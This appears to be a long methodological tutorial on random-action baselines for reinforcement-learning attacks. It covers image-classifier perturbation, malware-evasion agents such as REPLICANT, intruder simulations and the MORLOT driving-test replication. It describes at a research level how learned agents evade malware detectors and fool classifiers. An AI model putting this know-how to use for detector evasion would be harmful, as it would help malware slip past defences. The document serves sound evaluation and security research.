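# Random-action baselines for reinforcement-learning attacks

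## What a random-action baseline measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Security researchers use it to attack other machine-learning systems. The attacking program repeatedly changes a file, an image or a message until the target system makes a mistake, and over many attempts it learns which changes tend to work.

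A random-action baseline runs the same attack, with the same possible changes and the same number of attempts, but picks each change at random instead of using a learned policy. The difference between the two success rates measures how much the learning contributed. Without the baseline, a high success rate is hard to interpret, because an attack can do well for reasons unrelated to learning.

### An attack as a reinforcement-learning problem

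Suppose a program names the fruit in a photograph, and someone wants to test how easily it makes mistakes. They set up an attack that edits a photo of an apple until the program, called the target, names something else. The attack may use eight edits, called the action set: turn the picture by a few degrees, brighten it, darken it, blur it slightly, trim an edge, mirror it, add grain, or shift the colours a little. After ten of these edits, a person would still see an apple.

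An episode is one attempt on one photo. The attack sends the untouched photo to the target and gets back the label "apple". It now has a state to work from, which consists of the current photo, the target's latest label and the number of edits used so far. It picks an action, such as the blur. Ordinary image-editing code (the executor) applies the blur, and the target labels the new version. The reward is 1 if the new label is not "apple" and 0 if it is. If the label is still "apple", the attack picks another edit and applies it to the already blurred photo. The episode ends at the first wrong label or after the tenth edit, which is the step limit.

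*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives the usual formal version, for Atari video games. At step t the agent is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ, the environment responds with a new state sₜ₊₁ and a reward rₜ₊₁, and the score for an episode is the sum of its rewards. Rewards can take values other than 0 and 1. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) simulate an intruder in a company network. They give 100 points for reaching the goal, deduct 1 for every step and deduct 10 for an action that fails, so short episodes without failed actions score best. The state is whatever the intruder has discovered so far, and the set of allowed actions grows as the intruder discovers more.

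The remaining piece is the policy, the rule that picks the next edit from the state. A policy can be as simple as "always brighten". Reinforcement learning starts from an arbitrary policy, runs it on many practice photos, and keeps shifting it towards the actions that led to reward. The resulting learned policy might blur glossy red apples and shift the colours of green ones. Researchers then typically freeze it, run it on photos not used in training, and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of photos on which it succeeds.

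The random agent is also a policy. At each step it picks uniformly at random from the allowed edits, regardless of the photo, and rewards never change its behaviour. Ondřej and colleagues include one in their comparison as a "no-learning reference point".

### Three reasons why the attack can work

Suppose the learned policy gets 55% of the apple photos mislabelled. It is tempting to credit the policy, but there are two other candidates.

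The edits may simply be strong. If the fruit program's makers trained it only on upright, well-lit photos, a slight rotation could be enough to cause an error, and it would hardly matter which edit came first.

An attack may also get many tries. It queries the target after every edit and stops at the first wrong label, so one lucky edit in ten counts as a success. If each edit independently has a 4% chance of changing the label, the chance that at least one of ten edits does so is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. An attack with weak edits and no skill in choosing them would therefore still have a success rate that looks respectable.

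The policy may also have learned which edit suits which photo, or which order of edits works, in which case its choices are good and the training was worthwhile.

Comparing the learned attack with the untouched photos cannot separate these explanations, because the attack adds the edits, the extra tries and the trained policy all at once. The random agent has the same edits and the same ten tries as the learned policy, and differs only in choosing its edits at random.

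### Splitting the gain

Write S for the attack success rate, with "none" standing for the untouched photos. Then

S(learned) − S(none) = [S(random) − S(none)] + [S(learned) − S(random)]

The equation always holds because the right-hand side adds S(random) and then subtracts it. The first bracket is the action-set gain, which comes from the edits and the tries alone. The second is the policy gain, which comes from choosing the edits well.

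Suppose the target mislabels 10 of 200 unedited apple photos, 80 after the random agent makes its ten edits, and 110 under the learned policy. The error rates are 5%, 40% and 55%. The total gain of 50 percentage points splits into an action-set gain of 35 and a policy gain of 15, so 70% of the improvement needed no learning. A paper could accurately report only the first and last rates and an elevenfold increase in errors. That report would be the same if the random agent's rate had been 52% or 8%, although the policy gain would have been 3 or 47 points, respectively.

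The first bracket still combines the effects of edit strength and the number of tries. Separating them requires further runs with fewer tries. The policy gain is a net figure, so the difference of 30 photos could mean that the learned policy succeeded on 45 photos where the random agent failed and failed on 15 where it succeeded. The gain can also be negative, because a policy can learn a habit on its practice photos that works badly on new ones.

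Both brackets hold only for a stated budget and action set. If the limit were a hundred edits instead of ten, the random agent might reach 90%, leaving at most 10 points for any policy to gain. Adding one very strong edit to the list could have the same effect within ten steps. If none of the edits can affect the target, random and learned attacks will both stay at 5%, however good the training. A small policy gain can therefore mean that the learning failed, that the task was too easy to need learning, or that the edits could not affect the target. Reporting only the difference leaves out the three raw success rates, which help to tell these cases apart.

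### Where the practice comes from

Reinforcement-learning researchers used random baselines in game playing long before anyone needed them for attacks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which turned dozens of Atari games into a common test, compared its learning programs with an agent that pressed random buttons and with other simple agents, such as one that held the same button throughout. The learning programs beat these baselines in 40 of 55 games. In the other 15, learning showed no advantage, and in a few of those, including Tennis, the best recorded policy was to do nothing, which avoided losing points.

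Raw Atari scores are not comparable between games, so a convention grew up around the random agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, describe the value of random play as a fairly common reference point and give as an example a 2015 paper by Mnih and colleagues, which put random play at 0 and a human player at 1:

normalised score = (score − random) / (human − random)

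The numerator of the human-normalized score is the policy gain, which is the program's score minus the random-play score. Subtracting the random-play score can change the result a lot. *Atari-5* (2022) lists reference scores for the game Atlantis of 12,850 points for random play and 29,028 for an average human. A program that scored 20,000 would have 69% of the human score but would have covered only 44% of the distance from random play to the human score.

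*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) uses randomness to search for a policy, not to choose actions. Its method shifts all the parameters of a simple policy in a random direction, tries both that shift and its opposite, and moves the policy towards whichever earned more reward. On simulated walking robots, a standard test for elaborate learning algorithms, it matched the best algorithms of the time in the number of trials it needed and took at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method. The resulting policy has learned from reward, so its actions are not random. As a control for an attack, it would be a second learner and could not replace the random agent.

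The nearest precedent for the split into two gains comes from neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks. A search program assembles a network from a menu of parts, trains it and measures its accuracy. In several early systems a reinforcement-learning policy chose the parts, so the menu was its action set and the accuracy its reward. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) chose the parts at random and stopped training weak candidates early. Their best result on CIFAR-10, a standard image test, was an error of 2.85%, compared with the published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading system built on reinforcement learning. On a language test, random search scored 56.4 and ENAS 56.3 (lower is better). DARTS, which used gradients instead of reinforcement learning, still beat this baseline, but by less than earlier papers had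 suggested.

The ENAS and DARTS papers had included random baselines but tried too few random networks. By Li and Talwalkar's count, the ENAS paper tried one and the DARTS paper tried 24, while their own run tried more than 700 on a computing budget close to that of DARTS. The apparent advantage of learned search had come in part from this difference in the number of tries.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) measured the search strategy's contribution directly. For each of eight search methods, they drew eight random networks from that method's own search space, trained them exactly like the networks the method had found, and computed the relative improvement, (searched − random) / random. In the fruit example this would be 15/40, or 37.5%. Across five image datasets, their 40 results ranged from −3.4% to +2.9%, and 13 were below zero. Changing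 the training recipe moved accuracy by more than three percentage points, more than any of the searches did. Most of the quality credited to the search came from the search space and the training recipe, which people had designed.

Yang and colleagues used the average random network as their baseline. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) calls this random sampling, which takes a single draw without selection, and distinguishes it from random search, which makes many draws and keeps the best. A random agent with ten tries per photo is closer to random search, because the target's response identifies the successful try. Later results from neural architecture search show how much this difference affects what a baseline controls for.

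Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, suspected that earlier comparisons had used menus too small and too carefully refined for learning to matter. They ran a reinforcement-learning search on three menus of increasing size. Twenty random networks took roughly as much compute as one search, so the middle column below is the equal-compute baseline. The figures are percentage accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

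| Possible networks on the menu | One random network | Best of 20 random networks | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10²¹ | 74.1 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
| about 10²⁸ | 72.1 | 74.4 | 76.4 |
| about 10⁴³ | 71.7 | 74.1 | 76.6 |

From left to right, each row first adds tries and then adds learned choices. The tries add 1.3 points on the smallest menu and the choices add 0.9, while on the largest they add 2.4 and 2.5. Even the best of 250 random networks fell short of the learned search on all three menus, so the 2019 finding did not generalise to learned search as a whole. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) offers a simple explanation. The best of k random draws lands, on average, in the top 100/k per cent of the menu, so twenty draws reach the top 5%. Where the top 5% is nearly as good as the best, learned search can improve little on random draws. This is usual on menus that experts have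 already refined, but not on large and varied ones.

A similar argument now concerns code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. With a budget of $20 per problem, this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate code-evolution system, on four of nine mathematical problems. Restating one of the problems so that the search covered a wider class of functions improved every method's results more than switching methods did. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) counters that the simple baselines do not consistently beat both ShinkaEvolve and AlphaEvolve, another such system, in any of the domains tested, and reports that they do worse in the three it examines. The dispute is still open, but it seems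 to be following the course of architecture search, where a strong random baseline was followed by a narrower claim for the method.

### Random play is a reference point

Random play's success rate varies widely between environments, though putting it at zero on a scale can suggest that it achieves nothing. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) ran a random agent about 50 times on each of 43 small planning tasks, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The agent reached the goal 40% of the time on average, but it solved nine tasks on every run and never solved 13 within the limit. A learned policy could not improve on the random agent's success rate on the nine, while any success on the 13 would be an improvement. An attack on 200 photos will also include some photos on which random actions always succeed and some on which they never do, and the overall success rate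 conceals both groups.

Random play can also beat a capable system. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) compares methods on a preview of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. At 4,000 moves per game, a random agent solved six levels across the three private games, while a solver built on the language model GPT-4.1 solved five. The solver had a single run and the random agent's six is a median over five runs, so a one-level lead means little, but the solver showed no measurable gain over chance. The designers of the full benchmark kept random scores close to zero by running random play for up to a million steps and requiring that it solve no level beyond the opening tutorial (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*).

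Nobody does this for the attacker's side of an attack. The fruit program's makers did not choose the eight edits, and an attacker who assembles an action set has good reason to fill it with edits that work. The goal is also different. Random button presses rarely finish a puzzle, which takes a particular sequence of moves, whereas an attack succeeds as soon as the target goes wrong, and almost any disturbance can cause that. Writing about harm from AI systems in general, Marklund and colleagues reject random play as a stand-in for inaction, because an agent that acts at random has much the same effect as no agent in many environments but could do great damage in others. The same reasoning supports measuring S(none) and S(random) separately for attacks, since one can't be inferred from the other.

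A policy can outperform a random agent without using the state. *The Arcade Learning Environment* reports that in the Atari game Asterix, random play scored 288 and the best learner scored 987. An agent that held one well-chosen button for the whole game scored 650, slightly more than a human beginner. It achieved over half of the learner's gain over random play without using the screen. Similarly, the learned policy in the fruit example could achieve a positive policy gain by learning that blurring works better than mirroring and then blurring every photo.

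## How to build a random agent over the same action set

A random agent reuses all of the learned attack's code except the line that picks the next action, so it takes little work to build. Many researchers still leave it out. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security problems. They judged that 33 showed adequately how much the learned policy contributed, 18 showed it in part and 15 did not. Six of those 15 acknowledged the problem without trying to separate the sources of the gain. The reviewers recommend running the same environment with randomly sampled actions.

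The description "actions chosen uniformly at random" leaves several decisions open, so two teams can both use it for baselines that differ by tens of percentage points.

### The definition and the loop

Let A(s) be the set of actions that are valid in state s, and N(s) the number of actions in it. The random agent picks action a with probability

π(a | s) = 1/N(s) if a is in A(s), and 0 otherwise.

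Ondřej and colleagues define the random agent in their network simulation as one that chooses among the currently valid actions with equal probability, so the probabilities change only when the list of valid actions changes. In the fruit example, all eight edits are valid at the start, so each has a probability of 1/8. If the rules allow only one mirroring per photo, seven edits remain after the agent has mirrored it, and each has a probability of 1/7.

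One episode runs as follows:

```
actions = every action the learned policy can choose
state   = starting state of the item
if success(state): return "success"      # wrong before any change

repeat up to step_limit times:
    valid  = [a in actions if mask(state, a) allows it]
    if valid is empty: return "failure"
    action = one entry of valid, each with probability 1/len(valid)
    state  = execute(action, state)
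    if success(state): return "success"
return "failure"
```

The learned policy runs in the same code, with the same starting items and success check, except that the line that draws the action becomes `action = policy(state, valid)`. The random agent in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) has the same structure. It applies random modifications to a file until the classifier misses the file or the count reaches 50. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues released the attack environment from *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as open-source software with a standard interface, so that other researchers could connect their own agents, of which a random agent is the simplest to connect.

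The action list should come from the code that the learned policy runs on, because a shortened or tidied list can change the result a lot. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to modify Android malware so that detectors miss it. In one test, cutting the action set from more than 3,000 modifications to 662 lowered the learned policy's success rate from 95.5% to 76.6% and raised that of a rival tree-search method from 34.7% to 51.8%. If the two methods had used different lists, the comparison would have reflected differences between the lists as well as between the methods.

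### Validity masks

A validity mask is a rule that removes actions that are impossible or pointless in the current state. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes how to apply one to a learned policy. The policy network gives every action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces the score of each invalid action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, which makes its probability practically zero. If all the original scores are equal, this procedure produces a random agent that chooses uniformly among the valid actions. With four valid actions, each has a probability of 0.25, and if the mask removes one, the other three have about 0.33 each.

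An action mask can affect results more than the policy does. Huang and Ontañón tested masking in a small strategy game where the player must first pick the map square whose unit will receive an order. Usually only two squares hold a usable unit. An unmasked random agent picks one of them with a probability of 2/16, or 12.5%, on a 4 × 4 map, and 2/576, or 0.35%, on a 24 × 24 map. A game lasts at most 200 steps, so on the large map a random agent would pick a usable unit less than once per game on average without the mask, and at every step with it.

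Learned policies depend on masks too. On the 24 × 24 map, policies trained with the mask averaged 40 points, but the average fell to about 17 when Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training. Policies trained with a penalty for invalid actions instead of a mask never averaged more than 0.5. Anyone who compared a masked learned policy with an unmasked random agent in this game would mistake the effect of a hand-written rule for an effect of learning.

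The random agent needs the same action mask that the learned policy has during evaluation, without rules that exist only to help training. For example, REPLICANT's mask forces the policy to consult the detector at least every tenth step during training, and the baseline should omit this rule. If the learned policy has no mask, the random agent should have none either, and it will waste steps on invalid actions just as the learned policy can.

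The learned agent's own code often contains extra filters that are easy to overlook. In the simulation by Ondřej and colleagues, the random agent can scan the same network repeatedly, while the deep Q-learning agents discard scans they have already run. Another learned agent, which reasons about the roles of machines instead of their addresses, also discards repeated actions, as well as searches for data it already has and attacks on machines it already controls. The difference between that agent and the random one therefore includes the value of both the filters and learning. A second random agent that draws from the filtered list would separate the two. Hand-written filters count toward the action-set gain, but a filter that the researchers trained on attack results is part of the learned policy, so the random agent should not have it.

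### Uniform over what?

Many actions take parameters. The action type "scan a network", for example, requires the agent to choose which network to scan and from which machine. The random agent can draw a type first and then its parameters, or draw from the list of all complete combinations. Ondřej and colleagues count 1,034 combinations from five types in their scenario. The table gives the probability of each type under the two methods, before any mask is applied.

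| Action type | Combinations | Draw over types | Draw over combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a network | 44 | 20% | 4.3% |
| Find services | 121 | 20% | 11.7% |
| Find data | 121 | 20% | 11.7% |
| Exploit a service | 143 | 20% | 13.8% |
| Copy data out | 605 | 20% | 58.5% |

Copying data out takes the most parameters, so a draw over all combinations of actions and parameters selects it most often. The mask changes each action's share of the draw during an episode. At the start, the intruder has found no data, so copying is impossible. As it discovers more machines and files, the number of valid ways to copy grows faster than for any other action.

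The right method depends on the learned policy, because the random agent should draw from the same options the policy chooses among. If the policy picks only an action type and other code fills in the parameters, the baseline should draw a type and leave the parameters to that code. If the policy scores every combination of type and parameters, the baseline should draw from those combinations.

#### Duplicated actions

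The same problem appears when a list contains several versions of one action. Suppose the fruit attack has five edits and only blurring works. A random draw picks it with probability 1 in 5. If the designer replaces "blur" with four slightly different blurs that all have the same effect on the target, the list has eight entries, and the probability of drawing a useful one rises to 4 in 8.

With a limit of three edits, the random agent's success rate rises from 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A learned policy that always blurs succeeds every time with either list, so its policy gain shrinks from 51 points to 12.5, even though the attack can't do anything new. Duplicating a useless edit has the opposite effect. With one blur and four versions of mirroring, the random agent succeeds 33% of the time and the policy gain grows to 67 points. A designer could unintentionally make learning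 look more valuable than it is by duplicating edits like this.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to measure the tilt. They were studying learning algorithms that reward a policy for keeping its choices varied, and noticed that varied actions need not produce varied results. For an action a in state s, they add up the probabilities of all the other actions that lead to the same next state. They call this sum the action redundancy score, η(s, a). The probability of reaching that next state is then

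π(a | s) + η(s, a).

For each of the four blurs, this is 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2. The remedy is to group equivalent actions, draw a group uniformly, and then draw one action from it. In the fruit example, this restores the probability of 1 in 5.

The definition requires that two actions lead to exactly the same state, which is easy to check by applying both to the same item. Near-duplicates are harder to classify because there is no clear boundary between variants of one edit and two different edits. A light blur and a medium blur, for example, produce different pixels but may have the same effect on the target. Redundancy also depends on the state, since two edits can be equivalent on a plain background and differ on a busy one. It is therefore practical to run both versions. The main figure should come from the draw over the original list, because the learned policy chooses from that list. The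 grouped draw shows how much that figure depends on how the designer wrote the list.

#### Repeats

The definition gives every valid action the same probability at every step, so the agent may pick the same edit twice. Some attacks draw only from actions they have not yet tried. Suppose exactly one of the eight edits works on a given photo. In four tries, an agent that can repeat edits finds it 41% of the time, and one that cannot finds it 50% of the time. In eight tries, the figures are 66% and 100%.

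Whether repeating an action is wasteful depends on the action. A second blur makes the photo blurrier and may succeed where the first failed, while a second mirroring undoes the first. Some masks rule out repeats indirectly. REPLICANT's actions insert pieces of code from harmless apps, and its mask removes any piece that would add nothing new, including those already in the file, so the random agent can't insert the same piece twice.

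EvadeDroid, one of the older attacks in the REPLICANT comparison, also avoids repeats. It applies a random untried modification, queries the detector, and removes the modification unless the detector's confidence has dropped. Because it uses this feedback, it can't replace the random agent.

#### Stopping and submitting

Some action sets include "stop", which ends the episode. A learned policy can learn to avoid it, but a random agent will pick it by chance. In the earlier example, each edit had a 4% chance of changing the label, and ten edits succeeded 34% of the time. Adding "stop" as a ninth action cuts this to 19%, because many episodes end early. If the target checks every edit and the episode ends at the first success, stopping early has no benefit, so the random agent should run to the step limit.

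A "submit" action needs more care. In REPLICANT, the attacker decides at each step whether to modify the file or submit it to the detector. The random agent first picks "modify" or "submit" with equal probability, and if it picks "modify", it draws one of the valid modifications. It must make at least one modification between submissions, so it averages two per submission. Drawing from a single list of all the actions would have made a much weaker baseline. One of the action sets has 3,143 modifications, so "submit" would be one entry in 3,144. If the mask left most modifications valid, the agent would submit at least once in only about 3% of 100-step episodes, and it can't succeed without submitting.

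The two-stage draw is the better choice here because the learned policy also selects actions in two stages. The random agent makes both choices without learning, so the difference in performance measures the combined effect of learning when to submit and which modifications to make.

### Randomness inside the executor

The action "add grain" does not specify where each speck goes. If the image-editing code generates a new pattern every time, the executor adds randomness regardless of which policy picked the action.

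Suppose grain is the only edit that can fool the target, and each new pattern has a 4% chance of doing so. A policy that always adds grain tries ten patterns on each photo and succeeds on 34% of the photos. The random agent adds grain in about one step out of eight and succeeds on 5%. The policy gain of 29 points is real, but the policy has learned only to choose grain every time. Both attacks search at random for a pattern that works, and more training would not improve that search as long as the policy can't choose the pattern. A helper language model that writes new wording for each message adds the same kind of hidden search.

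Song, Li and colleagues (2020) observed in *MAB-Malware* that most earlier attacks on malware classifiers learned which type of change to make, then filled in its content at random. Their system instead treats a change and its content as a single action. When a new pair succeeds, the system adds it to the action list and can reuse it on other files.

Saving pairs of changes and content as actions gives the policy control over the hidden search, but it also makes the action set grow during training. The random baseline should draw from the original changes and content pool. If it drew from the saved pairs, it would benefit from what the learner had found, and the comparison would understate the policy's gain.

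Researchers can also directly measure how much the executor contributes to the success rates. They fix its random choices in advance, so that the same action on the same photo always gives the same result, and run both policies again. If both success rates fall sharply, much of the original success came from repeating the same action.

### Continuous actions

Some attacks choose a number from a continuous range instead of an entry from a list. The fruit attack might rotate a photo by any angle between −10 and 10 degrees. There are then infinitely many possible actions, so the random agent can't choose each with probability 1/N. The direct equivalent is to draw the angle uniformly from the allowed range, so that every one-degree interval has probability 1/20.

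This comparison may still be uneven. A learned policy might always choose rotations close to 10 degrees, while uniform draws average 5 degrees in either direction. If the learned policy does better, it could be because it makes larger changes. A second baseline removes this difference by using the learned policy's angle and choosing the direction at random.

Attacks on images often change thousands of pixels at once, and their size then needs a definition. Two are common. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. To build noise with an L2 norm of exactly ε, draw a random number for each pixel from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, call the result z, and rescale it:

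δ = ε · z / ‖z‖₂

All directions are equally likely, so the noise differs from the learned perturbation only in its direction.

Random noise with the same L∞ norm as an attack can have a different L2 norm. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, by Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, shows a perturbed Pong frame in which no pixel changes by more than 0.01 and the perturbation's L2 norm is 0.62. Noise that changed each of the frame's 84 × 84 pixels by 0.01 would have the same L∞ norm but an L2 norm of 0.84, about a third larger. Clipping pixel values to their valid range also makes the noise smaller, so researchers should measure its size after clipping.

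Zhao and colleagues argue that noise should be a standard baseline. They attack game-playing programs trained with reinforcement learning by altering their inputs. The attacker first observes a target playing and trains a separate model to predict its next actions, with more than 80% accuracy. The attacker then uses two standard methods, FGSM and PGD, to calculate which small change to the input would most disturb the model's prediction, and applies that change to the target's input. The baseline instead adds Gaussian noise of the same size.

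The calculated perturbations lowered the targets' scores no more efficiently than random noise. The tests covered three games, with three kinds of target in the pole-balancing game Cartpole. Zhao and colleagues concluded that earlier work had a serious gap and that "random noise jamming should be the baseline". The result applies to attackers who can only watch the target. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the prediction model fails once the attack pushes the game into situations it wasn't trained on, a problem that an attacker with access to the target's network would not have. Without the noise runs, the falling scores would have looked like evidence that the calculations worked, so the argument for the baseline holds even if this explanation is wrong.

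They make one exception, for attacks that disturb a single frame to change an action several steps later. With PGD, these attacks succeeded 79–89% of the time against one type of target in Space Invaders, at delays of one to nine steps, but only 6–28% of the time against another type in Pong. They regard delayed effects as an advantage over noise, but their table of success rates covers only FGSM and PGD. This claim needs a noise baseline too, because any disturbance that changes the course of the game can change a later action.

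### What a paper must report

Published descriptions often give too little detail to rebuild a random agent. In the review by McFadden and colleagues, only 27 of the 66 papers fully specified the agent's environment. The action set was unclear in 14 papers, and the rules for what happens after an action were unclear in 18. Even a careful description may rely on code that is not public. The REPLICANT team, for example, had to ask the developers of an earlier attack for the implementation behind some of its mask rules.

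Another team needs the following details:

- the full action list, with the range of every parameter, and whether the agent draws types, combinations or groups
- the mask, including any filters in the learned agent's own code and any rules that apply only during training
- whether the agent may repeat an action, and how it decides to stop or submit
- what the executor chooses at random, and from which pool or distribution
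- the step limit, the starting items and the success check
- for continuous actions, the distribution, the norm and the size of the noise
- the number of runs and the random seeds, with separate seeds for the policy and the executor

Most of this fits into a few sentences, and the code and seeds would supply the rest. For the fruit attack, the sentences could read: "At each step the random agent drew one of eight edits with equal probability. It could repeat any edit except mirroring, which it could use only once per photo. It had no stop action. The grain edit used a new random pattern each time. Each episode ended at the first wrong label or after ten edits. We ran the agent five times on the same 200 photos we used for the learned policy."

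## Keeping everything except the choice of action equal

A correctly built random agent can still give a misleading baseline if the rest of the attack isn't the same as it is for the learned policy. The experiment compares runs that use the learned policy with runs that use the random agent, so the effect of any other difference between them is included in the policy gain.

A mismatch that handicaps the random agent makes the policy gain too large, and one that favours it makes the gain too small. Handicaps are probably more common, because researchers spend longer debugging their own method than the baseline they expect it to beat.

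### Items and starting points

Both arms should attack the same items. In the earlier example, the random agent succeeded on 80 of 200 apple photos and the learned agent on 110, a policy gain of 15 points. If the random arm's script skips the ten photos that were misclassified before the attack, while the learned arm's script counts them as successes, the random agent's rate falls to 70 out of 190, or 37%. The learned rate stays at 55%, so the policy gain rises to 18 points. In the logs, the two arms then have different numbers of episodes, and only the learned arm has successes at step zero. Comparing item identifiers is a better check than comparing totals, since two different sets of 200 photos have the same total.

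Both arms should also start each item from the same state. An arm that starts closer to making the target fail will succeed more often, whichever policy it runs. The starting state is the unedited file for a photo and a whole traffic scene for a driving simulation. Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, gave all their methods the same opening scenes, with sunny weather, another car 10 metres ahead and pedestrians 20 metres away. In attacks on language models, the starting states can differ when the learned arm inherits starting templates from training. Logging the first state of every episode makes it easy to check that they match.

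### The executor and the limits

Both arms should use the same version of the executor with the same settings. If the blur is slightly stronger in the learned arm, for example, the gain attributed to the policy will include the effect of the stronger blur. Researchers can check for such differences by applying the same action to the same item in both arms, with the same random seed, and comparing the outputs.

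When the budget is in hours, the computer matters because a faster one runs more episodes in the same time. Haq and colleagues used two kinds of computer but ran all the methods for a given route on the same kind.

A difference in step limits can make a learned policy look better than the random agent even if it has no skill. With the earlier 4% chance per edit, ten edits succeed on 33.5% of photos and five on 18.5%, so an unskilled policy with ten edits would show a gain of 15 points over a random agent with five. The longest failed episode in each arm shows the limit the code actually applied. Checking whether an action that fails or does nothing uses up a step in both arms is also useful.

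The stopping rule determines when an episode ends before the limit. Simulated drives in the experiments by Haq and colleagues took about five minutes, so a four-hour run fits about 48. If hopeless drives were cut short only in the learned arm, bringing its average down to three minutes, that arm would get 80 attempts. Logs should record the number of episodes per run and why each one ended.

### Deciding what counts as a success

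The success check should use the same rule in both arms and run equally often. If each edited version of a photo has an independent 4% chance of passing the check, checking the label after each of ten edits gives a success on 33.5% of photos, while checking only the final version gives a success on 4%.

Researchers can easily miss this mismatch because they were hoping for a low random success rate. One sign of it is that all the random agent's successes fall on the last step of an episode. Another is that a type of failure is common in the learned arm but absent from the random one.

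Many attacks also need a validity check, which rejects successes that do not count, such as a photo so distorted that nobody would recognise an apple. Suppose 20 of the random agent's 80 successes are invalid, and 10 of the learned policy's 110. The measured policy gain then depends on where the researchers apply the check:

| Validity check applied to | Learned successes | Random successes | Policy gain |
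|---|---|---|---|
| neither arm | 110 | 80 | 15 points |
| both arms | 100 | 60 | 20 points |
| random arm only | 110 | 60 | 25 points |
| learned arm only | 100 | 80 | 10 points |

Reporting the successes before and after the check, for each arm, shows which row applies.

In driving tests, an invalid success is a crash that no driver could have avoided. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a crash only if a second, independently trained driving policy completes the same test. The second policy has weaknesses of its own and fails 2.5% of randomly generated tests, so the check probably discards some genuine faults. They apply the check to every method they compare, including random testing.

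### What training leaves behind

The experiment tests the learned policy's weights, so the random agent should not have them. But training often leaves other useful material, such as stored answers from the target, a list of items that turned out to be easy, or a tuned threshold. If the random agent could use the same material, the researchers should give it to both arms or to neither. Otherwise the measured policy gain will be too large. If an arm uses stored answers, its logs will show fewer queries than checks. Listing every file that each arm loads at the start will reveal most of the other material.

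Test items that appeared in training can also skew the comparison. The policy may have memorised what works on them, which would make its gain larger than it would be on new items. Comparing the identifiers in the training and test logs shows whether any items overlap.

### A collision detector that worked for only one arm

Haq and colleagues matched nearly all of these conditions, but one mismatch undermined their main result. Their system, MORLOT, searches for situations in which self-driving software breaks a requirement. The target was TransFuser, then the highest-ranked public driving system on the leaderboard of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. MORLOT controls the weather, the light, a pedestrian and a vehicle in front of the target. Each of its 17 actions makes a small change, such as raising the front vehicle's throttle by 0.1.

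The target has six requirements. It must stay in its lane, avoid hitting vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, reach its destination in time and obey traffic lights. MORLOT uses Q-learning, with one table per requirement that lists the expected reward for each action in each state. At each step, it picks an action from the table for whichever requirement seems closest to being broken, leaving out those it has already broken.

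Random search had the same possible changes, starting scenes and four hours per run as MORLOT. Over ten runs on each of three routes, MORLOT broke significantly more requirements than random search on every route. The largest contrast was in collisions with the vehicle in front. MORLOT caused them in all ten runs on two routes and in two runs on the third, while random search caused none in 30 runs. Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the front vehicle well enough to cause such a crash.

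Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment with the published code. They found an initially undocumented configuration option, named "RL", that changes how the software detects violations.

The simulator's sensors write violations to a file. With the option on, MORLOT reads the file at every step, and the software deletes it after each reading. The random arm's code reads the file only at the end of an episode, so it can find only violations from the last step. For everything earlier it has to rely on the distances between objects, which the simulator calculates from the centres of their collision boxes. Depending on the angle of a crash, that distance can stay above zero even when the boxes overlap, and the random arm then misses the collision. With the option off, the random arm gets the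 sensor detections too. The published code had it on by default. (One sentence in the replication paper swaps the two settings, but its method section and results agree with this account.)

Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and both versions of the random agent 20 times on each route, at four hours per run and 720 hours in total. The table gives the mean number of violations per run.

| Method | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
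|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random, with sensor detection | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |
| Random, without sensor detection | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |

MORLOT appears to gain 4.45, 10.85 and 4.35 violations per run over the random agent without sensor detection. When both agents use sensor detection, the differences are −0.05, 1.00 and 0.15.

The statistical tests compared how many of the six requirements each method broke. A Friedman test, which uses rankings to check whether several methods differ, found a difference on every route. In pairwise Dunn tests, MORLOT and the random agent with sensor detection did not differ significantly on any route (p = 1.00, 0.86 and 1.00), and both beat the random agent without sensor detection (p < 0.0001 each time). MORLOT and the random agent without sensor detection reproduced the original results, which suggests that the original comparison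 used the default setting.

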